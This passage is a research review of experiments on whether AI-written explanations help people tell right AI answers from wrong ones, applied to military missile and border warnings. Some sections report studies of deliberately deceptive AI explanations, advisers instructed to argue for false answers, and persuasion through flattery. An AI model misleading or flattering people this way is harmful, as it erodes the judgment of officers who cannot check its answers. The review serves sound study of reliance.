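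Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the AI's answer tended to help people when the AI was right and mislead them when it was wrong, so these effects largely canceled out. On book reviews, however, people with explanations did slightly better when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes themselves, and may have learned to ignore the AI.

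The logic questions came closest to testing written rationales. One of the researchers wrote a short argument for each option, including the wrong ones. Some participants read only the argument for the AI's answer, and others also read the argument for its second choice. This early two-sided explanation was not significantly better or worse than the one-sided kind, either on the logic questions or on the review tasks.

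The confidence score, by contrast, was useful. Seven of the AI's eight mistakes on the 50 beer reviews were in the half with lower confidence scores, so a reader who double-checked only that half would have looked at nearly all of the mistakes. For the border warning, a well-tested estimate of 62 percent might likewise be more useful than a paragraph defending the warning.

Two reviews have pooled experiments of this kind. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) compared people who had AI predictions and explanations with people who had predictions alone. In 11 comparisons with 999 observations, the average gain from explanations was 0.07 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.53). *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag,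 2026) repeated the comparison with three times as many articles and 7,706 participants. The average gain was 0.09 standard deviations, which was statistically significant but tiny, equal to 0.9 percentage points if people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not significant.

These averages could hide a harmful effect, because accepting more advice raises accuracy when most of it is right, even if people get worse at catching mistakes. Most of the explanations were highlighted words, rules or lists of influential inputs, whereas fluent prose from a language model might inform people better or persuade them more.

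### The Army Research Laboratory experiment

Laura Marusich of the Army Research Laboratory studied this question before chatbots were common. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) reported that people could tell to some extent when an AI was wrong, and that explanations did not significantly change this ability. In the new experiment, Marusich and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's written explanations change it.

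The researchers recruited 320 people online and divided them into eight groups of 40. Half the groups judged whether students would pass a course, and half judged whether people earned more than $108,000 a year. For each topic, one group received only GPT-4o's prediction. The other three also received an explanation, which was neutral for one group, persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. After six practice cases, each person judged 20 more. The facts about the student or worker stayed on the screen, and the explanation appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. After each decision, participants rated their confidence and learned whether they were right.

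For the extremely persuasive texts, the researchers asked GPT-4o to use "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". One case was a 28-year-old executive who worked 28 hours a week. According to the neutral text, this was less than full-time, but executives often receive bonuses and stock options. The extremely persuasive text described her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph" and her short hours as a strategic choice. Both texts drew on the same list of facts, which participants could already read.

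Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44), although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive texts would make people less accurate. People's confidence matched their accuracy about equally well in all four conditions.

People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). Persuasive explanations had a similar effect, but it fell just short of significance. Extremely persuasive ones seemed to increase reliance less, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. If officers respond in the same way, rationales would increase their reliance on the AI even without emotive language.

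In every condition, people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But much of the increase in reliance came from people following wrong predictions. The researchers had not planned this exploratory analysis in advance, which makes its findings more likely to be due to chance.

However, the finding fits the other results. Each case had only two possible answers, so anyone who followed a wrong prediction made a wrong decision. GPT-4o was right about 70 percent of the time, so following its right predictions one percentage point more often adds 0.7 points to accuracy, and following its wrong ones one point more often subtracts 0.3. If reliance rises while accuracy stays the same, reliance on wrong predictions must rise about 2.3 times as much as reliance on right ones.

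The Army experiment rules out a large gain in accuracy from these texts but not a small one. With 80 people for each kind of explanation, it had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations between two conditions. The average gain that Haag calculated is about a fifth of that, and detecting it reliably would take roughly 1,900 people in each condition.

Two other exploratory results count against persuasive texts. People took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive ones, even though the researchers started the timer only once the full text was on the screen. The times varied widely, so the size of the delay is uncertain, but any delay would matter in a missile warning. Fewer people outperformed GPT-4o with persuasive texts (18 of 80) or extremely persuasive ones (19 of 80) than with the prediction alone (24) or neutral texts (25), but this difference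 was not statistically significant.

GPT-4o was already dated when the paper appeared. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found that the instructions changed the style of the texts in broadly the same way. They therefore expect people to respond similarly to the newer texts, but no participants read them. A bigger difference from military warning is that participants learned the right answer within seconds, 20 times in a row, which is practice a commander rarely gets.

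### When sources agree

Rationales for warnings often mention that several sources agree. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested how people respond to this. Its 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately.

People followed the AI more often when they could see that the two assessments agreed, but seeing that the assessments disagreed did not change their decisions. Agreement was no reason to trust the advice more, because the researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

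Agreement between independent sources is often good evidence outside the laboratory, so the participants were following a sensible rule in a setting where it didn't work. The same rule would mislead an officer if the apparent agreement were only a language model's inference, as may have happened with the Chinese ship.

### Five groups and eight hard problems

The Arizona State experiment, funded in part by the US Office of Naval Research and DARPA, tested more kinds of explanation on fewer people. Palod and colleagues gave high school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem, which is roughly the position of a commander who can't check the original data.

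Each participant received four right answers and four wrong ones from DeepSeek R1 and had to decide which were right. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups of 25 people received a different kind of explanation or none. The last column of the table shows d′, calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| What people received | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct | False trust | d′ |
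|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

People who saw only the AI's answer did little better than a coin toss. People who read the two-sided explanation accepted the same share of all answers, 57.3 percent, so they were no more ready to believe the AI. But they accepted more of its right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, which is what a commander would want from a rationale.

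### Did one-sided texts only persuade?

The figures reported by Palod and colleagues do not support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations really help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Compared with the answer alone, one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8 points. Full reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. A text that only persuaded people would have raised both rates by similar amounts.

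False trust was highest when people saw only the answer, yet the paper's introduction also states that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. Palod and colleagues acknowledge the answer-only result in a footnote and suggest that people with limited knowledge can't tell whether an answer is right when they see nothing else. That reason is plausible, but it also means that these people got something useful from the explanations.

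The experiment better supports a narrower claim, that two-sided explanations are safer than one-sided ones. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (p = 0.017). In the same model, correct judgments were significantly more common with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone (p = 0.032).

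Even these results are fragile. They were the only two significant results among the model's twelve comparisons, which covered two-sided explanations against each of the four alternatives on three measures of judgment. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for making that many comparisons. In a simpler analysis in the same paper, the gain in accuracy over the answer alone was 7.3 points, but the plausible range ran from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 17. For an individual, 7.3 points is just over half an extra correct judgment out of eight.

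The paper does not report a test comparing one-sided explanations with the answer alone, although its main claim depends on that comparison. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that one-sided explanations raise accuracy by 4.9 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 5 to a gain of 15. The experiment therefore can't show whether one-sided explanations inform people or only persuade them. A few hundred people in each group would give a much clearer answer.

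The two experiments may have had different results partly because of what the explanations contained. GPT-4o's explanations mostly restated facts that participants already had. An explanation of a calculus problem contains steps that the reader did not have, and a high school graduate may notice that one of them is wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that language models' explanations helped much more in a test with law school logic questions.

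### Helpful explanations and familiar problems

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83 percent of one-sided explanations and 56.5 percent of reasoning traces. A different model wrote the one-sided explanations without access to R1's reasoning, so the explanations that made people feel best informed could not have been based on how R1 reached its answer.

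These ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly. This is partly because most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace was a useful warning sign. A developer who rewrote every trace as clear, satisfying prose could remove that sign.

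The benefit of an explanation also seemed to depend on what people already knew. Among those who thought they could solve a problem with more time, 64 percent of judgments were correct with a two-sided explanation and 47 percent with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, 62 percent were correct with the explanation and 80 percent with the answer alone. The objections may have led some of these people to abandon a correct judgment. But few participants said they knew any answer immediately, so the reversal could easily be due to chance. The reversal is still worth testing for in experienced warning officers, who may recognize a false alarm before they read anything.

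### What these rates would mean for the border warnings

The Arizona State figures can illustrate how much such differences would matter when most warnings are false. In the earlier example, 90 of 585 warnings (15.4 percent) are true. Suppose officers accepted true warnings as often as the participants accepted right answers, and false warnings as often as the participants accepted wrong ones. Nobody knows whether these rates would carry over from exam problems to warnings.

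| What the officer receives | True warnings accepted, of 90 | False warnings accepted, of 495 | Share of accepted warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 54 | 268 | 17% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 59 | 252 | 19% |
| One-sided explanation | 67 | 287 | 19% |
| Full reasoning trace | 68 | 267 | 20% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61 | 232 | 21% |

Even with the two-sided explanation, about four in five accepted warnings would be false. The explanation's likelihood ratio is 1.44 (67.7 divided by 46.9), far below the 5.5 needed to make an accepted warning as likely true as false. It would still be useful, because the officer would respond to about seven more attacks and 36 fewer false alarms than with the warning alone.

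The best kind of explanation would depend on how much harm each error does. An officer with the full reasoning trace would accept about seven more true warnings than one with the two-sided explanation, but also about 35 more false ones. The full trace would therefore be better if a missed attack does more than about 5.4 times as much harm as a false response. The one-sided explanation would be worse than the full trace however the two harms compare, because the officer would accept slightly fewer true warnings and about 20 more false ones. A full trace may also be too long to read when a warning leaves little time.

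Real officers would probably accept warnings less readily than the participants accepted answers, because half the answers were right and most warnings are false. Suppose an officer could tell true warnings from false ones as well as the group with two-sided explanations told right answers from wrong ones, but accepted only 30 percent of true warnings. The officer would then accept about 14 percent of false ones. About 27 percent of the accepted warnings would be true, which looks like an improvement, but the officer would have dismissed the warnings of 63 of the 90 attacks.

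## When does an explanation inform, and when does it only convince?

A reader can check the steps of a calculus solution, but can only guess whether a claim about a stranger's income is right. This difference may explain why explanations help people in some experiments and not in others.

### Can the reader check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that there is a way through, a person can either trust it or solve the maze. But if the AI also draws the route, the person can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall.

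Fok and Weld list the results of earlier experiments on 29 tasks. In five of them, the explanation allowed people to check the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people did just as well by this standard when they received only the AI's answer and a confidence score. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations as checkable or not after the results were public, and some of their classifications are debatable.

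When people can check an AI's explanations, even a poor AI need not make them less accurate. Suppose an AI identifies objects in photographs correctly only 10 percent of the time, but an analyst can always tell from its explanation whether it is right. The analyst is right 80 percent of the time alone. If the analyst accepts the AI's correct answers and identifies the other 90 percent of the objects unaided, the analyst will be right 82 percent of the time (10 plus 80 percent of 90).

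Military warnings are harder to check than mazes. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, its argument is wrong, but there may still be another way out. Likewise, an attack may still be coming even if officers refute the AI's rationale. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits and ask which is nearest. They expect that a drawn route to one exit would not help much, because the reader has nothing to compare it with, but that the shortest routes to all three would. Similarly, the staff need to know whether an attack explains the 38 trucks better than Monday's exercise does, so a rationale that argues only for an attack would not help them much.

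A warning is about the future, so nothing in its explanation can confirm it. At best, an explanation may reveal an obvious fault. For example, it might show that an AI diagnosed lung cancer because of a mark on the scan that lies outside the lung. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because an AI often makes a bad decision for a believable reason.

Whether an explanation helps people catch an AI's mistakes also depends on how much effort checking takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five maze studies with 731 people and a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers about equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, which took much more work to solve unaided, explanations reduced this overreliance. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier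 to follow and when correct answers paid more.

The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. This is more encouraging than the view that people inevitably defer to machines, because a commander has a great deal to gain from being right. But someone with four minutes to respond to a missile warning may not have time to check, however strong the incentive.

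### Logic questions and visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* provides the best evidence that AI-written explanations can inform people. In one of its experiments, 80 university students each answered ten law school logic questions. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of them correctly and four incorrectly. Each group of 20 students received ChatGPT-5's answers with a different kind of support. In the table, correcting a wrong answer means rejecting it and choosing the right one.

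| What came with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An explanation written by a person | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations corrected more of its wrong answers, whereas explanations that only persuaded would have led them to correct fewer. They were also the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60 percent. But they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected, and each group had only 20 students. The paper reports the same test statistic for corrections and for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

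The human explanations came from the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on such questions. Perhaps ChatGPT-5 wrote better explanations.

The same paper had a very different result with visual puzzles, where explanations made the participants more confident but not more accurate. Twenty-seven students had to work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. They first chose an answer, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a written explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but the explanation raised it from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

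In a second puzzle experiment with 100 students, those given written explanations corrected 16.2 percent of the AI's wrong answers, while those given probabilities corrected 37.5 percent. The differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

The contrast may arise because words suit a verbal argument, whereas a reader has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. But the written explanations of the puzzles also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the paper acknowledges that its experiments cannot separate these causes. Another difference is that a logic question comes with all the text a reader needs to test the argument. An officer reading a rationale that interprets a minister's speech is in a similar position if the full text is available, but one reading a description of a radar image may be closer to the students with the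 puzzles.

### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources can make an answer easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. They varied whether the AI's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, three links or both. The table includes d′, calculated from the two acceptance rates.

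| What came with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The first d′ is negative because the misleading questions made people find wrong answers more believable than right ones. Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

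The explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When the AI was wrong and gave no links, 65.3 percent of people who saw only the answer said they would ask one, compared with 27.6 percent of those who also saw an explanation. An officer satisfied with a rationale may likewise not ask the question that would have exposed the error.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. Some treated the presence of links as a sign of quality, which would have made them more willing to accept wrong answers too. The benefit probably came from the minority who read the sources, and 45 people wrote that they had rejected an answer because the links contradicted it. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so readers could use them to find mistakes. A link to a summary that repeated a mistake would have made the wrong answer look better supported.

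Contradictions inside an explanation can also make readers doubt an answer. One explanation in the experiment included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share only about half. People still accepted 69.7 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it did not. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, so the difference may be due to those particular questions. As models improve, their wrong explanations will probably contain fewer contradictions, so readers will have this clue less often.

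### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

People might still learn from experience not to trust an unreliable AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was usually GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether right or wrong. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

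The table shows how many participants switched to the AI's answer in that last conversation. The first two rows come from separate experiments, and the last two from a third experiment that randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not.

| Participants in the fifth conversation | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
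| Unsure of their answer, without feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to distrust the bad adviser, but 61 percent of those who were unsure still followed it after four failures in a row. Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. People who were confident of a correct answer abandoned it for the consistently wrong adviser's answer nearly half the time.

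In the second experiment, participants without feedback rated the bad adviser as wrong more often than the good one, but followed it just as readily. Participants who rated their own expertise in the subject highly were no harder to persuade, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder.

These conversations differ from a written rationale because the AI could answer objections and was trying to persuade. In one version of the third experiment, people received only a single sentence stating the supposedly correct answer. Fewer people switched than after a conversation, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25 percent followed the good adviser and 6 percent the bad one. Without feedback, 19 percent followed the good adviser and 16 percent the bad one. A written rationale falls between a single sentence and a conversation. The participants had no financial reason to be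 accurate, and a commander would have far more at stake.

Feedback taught people how much to trust the adviser overall, but didn't necessarily help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In the first experiment, participants answered the last question correctly 51 percent of the time before the conversation and 47 percent afterward. On that question, the AI was no more persuasive when it argued for the right answer than when it argued for a wrong one. Across the experiments, arguments for the truth had a clear advantage only among people who were already confident. The estimated advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50 percent confident and 17 points for those who were 90 percent confident.

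Experts who practice together may learn more. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues studied 23 experienced quiz players in a tournament with AI teammates. On some questions, each team gave its own answer, then saw answers and explanations from two AIs. When the AIs disagreed, how often the players chose the right one rose from 27.1 to 75.0 percent over the tournament. They gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one in only 1.7 percent of cases. The players knew the subject, could watch which AIs answered correctly, and chose new AI teammates between rounds.

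### Feedback when attacks are rare

A commander's situation is much less favorable. Jones and colleagues point out that real-life feedback may arrive late, depend on many other factors, or never come.

Even prompt feedback can mislead when attacks are rare. In the border example, 84.6 percent of warnings are false, although the system detects nine attacks in ten. If warnings are independent, four in a row will all be false about half the time (0.846 to the fourth power is 0.51). The participants learned that their adviser was worthless from four failures in a row. A commander who learned in the same way might well give up on a useful system.

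If attacks came in one period in 10,000 instead of one in 100, only about 0.2 percent of the same system's warnings would be true. A commander who received ten warnings would have a 98 percent chance of seeing no true ones. The commander would learn that warnings are usually false, but could not learn how a rationale for a real attack differs from a rationale for a false alarm.

A single outcome is also a poor guide to whether somebody was right to rely on the AI. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which the AI gives the same advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judging by the outcome would make following the advice right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. By that standard, a commander may be right to respond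 to a warning that turns out to be false.

### Why wrong explanations convince

Readers who can't check an answer and seldom learn whether it was right have to judge the explanation by how it reads. Gor and colleagues compared the features of AI explanations that the quiz players accepted with those of the correct explanations. The players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the wording of the question, but coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. Only the use of specific evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both acceptance and correctness. A language model graded coherence and some of the other features. The study did not vary the features experimentally, so it can't show that quotations caused the players' choices.

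Detail can be persuasive in itself. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people preferred longer and more detailed explanations. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants had GPT-5 as their adviser and others had a fellow participant. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59 percent of conversations, compared with 13 percent for human advisers. It persuaded participants in 83 percent of conversations, compared with 65 percent for human advisers. But mathematics didn't predict which of GPT-5's conversations succeeded, while flattery did, so the extra detail may have mattered less than the figures suggest.

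People may also treat the ability to give an explanation as a sign of competence, which is often reasonable with other people. On the last question of the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65 percent of the time when they argued for the truth and 33 percent when they argued for a falsehood. They did worst when defending a false answer that they had themselves thought was false. GPT-5's success rates were closer together, at 78 and 63 percent. This difference between people and AI was not statistically significant, but if it is real, officers who are used to hearing doubt in a colleague's voice will get fewer such cues from an AI.

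Training may strengthen these effects. Developers often train language models by having people choose the answer they prefer from several. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is why models explain themselves at length even when nobody asks. If the people choosing can't tell which answer is correct, they may choose the one that is most satisfying to read, and the model will learn to write more like it.

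Explanations can persuade people even on questions of common sense. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues asked people to rate the plausibility of answers from 1 to 5. One question was where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. Its argument against the bedroom was that many people share one. The table shows results averaged across the paper's two sets of questions.

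| What people read | Rating of right answers | Rating of wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Argument for it | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Argument against it | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both arguments | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Every kind of argument brought the ratings of right and wrong answers closer together. The arguments contained no new evidence, only descriptions of circumstances that would make an answer more or less likely, like the remark in the border rationale that armies have used exercises to hide attacks. Even arguments for right answers lowered those answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for an obvious answer makes readers wonder whether it is obvious. The ratings of answers without arguments came from different people in an earlier study, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

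Reading both sides helped in the Arizona State experiment but not here. Readers might learn something new from an objection to the solution of a hard exam problem, but people judging common-sense questions already knew the answer, so an objection could only make them doubt it.

### Deliberately misleading explanations

So far, most of the wrong explanations came from researchers who wanted to study mistakes, but an adversary could have stronger motives for producing them. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) collected 23,840 responses from 1,192 people to test whether an AI can strengthen false beliefs by explaining them. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than both honest explanations and deceptive verdicts without an explanation.

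Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked 205 people how much they trusted AI answers that were either right, with honest explanations, or wrong, with misleading ones. In about 65 percent of cases, people said they based their trust mainly on the explanation. In those cases, average trust was almost the same for misleading explanations (4.53 on a seven-point scale) as for honest ones (4.59). When people relied on their own knowledge, they distinguished the two much better, with averages of 4.47 for misleading explanations and 5.76 for honest ones.

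Difficulty had a similar effect. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for misleading explanations and 4.98 for honest ones. On hard questions, people trusted the misleading explanations slightly more. Misleading explanations therefore posed the greatest risk on the questions where readers most needed help. The study measured stated trust, not reliance. Its main analysis also treated each person's answers as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

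An intruder who could change only a warning system's rationales might therefore still do serious harm. Officers might not recognize the intrusion even if they noticed that the rationales were wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who had talked to the consistently wrong adviser thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have been told to mislead them (5.9). An officer who was equally unsure might report a software fault when they should investigate an attack.

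### Planted evidence

An enemy can also get the system to produce a convincing rationale by faking evidence, without tampering with the system itself. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies wanted Germany to expect the main invasion at the Pas-de-Calais, the part of France closest to England. They invented an army group in southeast England, using dummy landing craft, fake radio traffic and reports from double agents. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the real landings.

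A modern warning model given the same evidence could have faithfully explained how the landing craft, the radio traffic and the agents' reports led to its warning. German officers could have traced every statement in that explanation to a source. Another reconnaissance flight would have photographed the same dummy landing craft, and the three kinds of evidence would have seemed to confirm one another because the same planners had made them agree.

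A faithful explanation would still have had some value, because the officers could have learned from it which evidence to doubt. But to discover the deception, they would have needed evidence the Allies did not control, such as a captured document or an agent the British had not turned.

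## Do soldiers and officers respond as other people do?

Military participants seem more cautious than civilians about AI advice, but the evidence is thin. At West Point, the US Army's academy, cadets followed an AI's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of about the same age. Israeli personnel approved strikes less readily when software recommended them than when intelligence officers did. Neither result shows that a written rationale would help an officer tell a true warning from a false one, because the cadets received advice without reasons and the Israeli experiments, which did test explanations, focused on how readily people approved strikes.

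### Cadets and bad advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or younger and had some university education. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft under time limits of 10 or 7 seconds.

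In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their first judgment or switch. The survey described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. The advice came with no rationale and was as likely to be wrong as right.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
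| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The last two rows are shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was good or bad. Counting only the rounds with bad advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI.

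The researchers also conclude from the last row that cadets were just as likely as the public to reject good advice, but this looks doubtful. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and eight of every 18 rounds included AI advice, so one would expect about 524 easy rounds with advice. The table covers 516, nearly all of them, so the 229 must include many in which a cadet had been right from the start and had no reason to switch. If half the advice was right, as the design intended, cadets switched to the AI's answer in about 11 percent of the rounds where that answer was right, and the public did so in about 10 percent. The cadets therefore took good advice about as often as the public and bad advice much less often.

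The military participants may have been better at the task. The public did hardly better than guessing in the practice rounds, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

The comparison also covers only rounds in which participants could check the advice. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, in which one of the three features was not visible and nobody could tell from the picture whether the adviser was right. But a commander who reads a description of a radar image usually cannot tell whether the advice is right either.

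Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public made almost no distinction. In the experiment, the advisers described this way were right no more often than the others, although Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-placed confidence, which it often would be outside the experiment. A rationale that mentions a model's extensive testing could likewise make officers more willing to accept its false warnings.

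The experiment could not measure another error that matters in early warning, which is failing to act because the system has raised no alert.

### When people know that the adviser is a machine

In a much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers in Israel and the United States built a replica of a real system that supports targeting decisions and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was especially clear when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Legal scholars have often assumed the opposite, that people would approve whatever the software recommended.

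The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, adds that explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. This study is probably the closest public research has come to testing explanations on military personnel.

But the gap in approval may have closed because participants approved more of the software's recommendations, fewer of the officers', or both. Approving more of the software's recommendations is an improvement only if the additional targets are sound. Shereshevsky also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

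Reluctance to believe a machine is safer in targeting than in early warning. An officer who doubts a recommended target can usually leave it alone, because the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Doubting a warning, however, may leave troops exposed to a real attack.

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the British government, found a similar reluctance among senior British officials. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts. They then ran an exercise about election security in which 16 senior officials discussed invented results from a machine-learning system. The officials examined these results much more critically than they usually would other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with output that people could not interpret, and they wanted other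 sources to confirm it. They were willing to use AI output to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for high-stakes action.

The officials generally had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to determine what caused them. In the border example, they would probably have trusted the count of 38 trucks more than the sentence a language model adds to explain why the trucks were there.

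It is less clear how much information about the system such officials should have. Some asked for technical details, such as how developers had trained and evaluated the models. But Hughes and colleagues, drawing on an interview, warn that detailed information about a tool could lead decision-makers to give the tool more weight and disregard other sources.

The officials knew researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Hughes and colleagues also expected decision-makers to ask for fewer assurances as AI became more familiar, and it has become much more familiar since 2024.

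Such caution also depends on knowing that AI was involved. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials apparently learned this only when they investigated the report, so a habit of double-checking machine output would not have helped them before then.

Distrust does not always stop people from adopting a system. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. The officers supported AI that makes battlefield decisions under machine supervision more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace kinds of warfare that go against their preferences. If they feel a similar obligation to use AI warnings, they might act on a warning they doubt.

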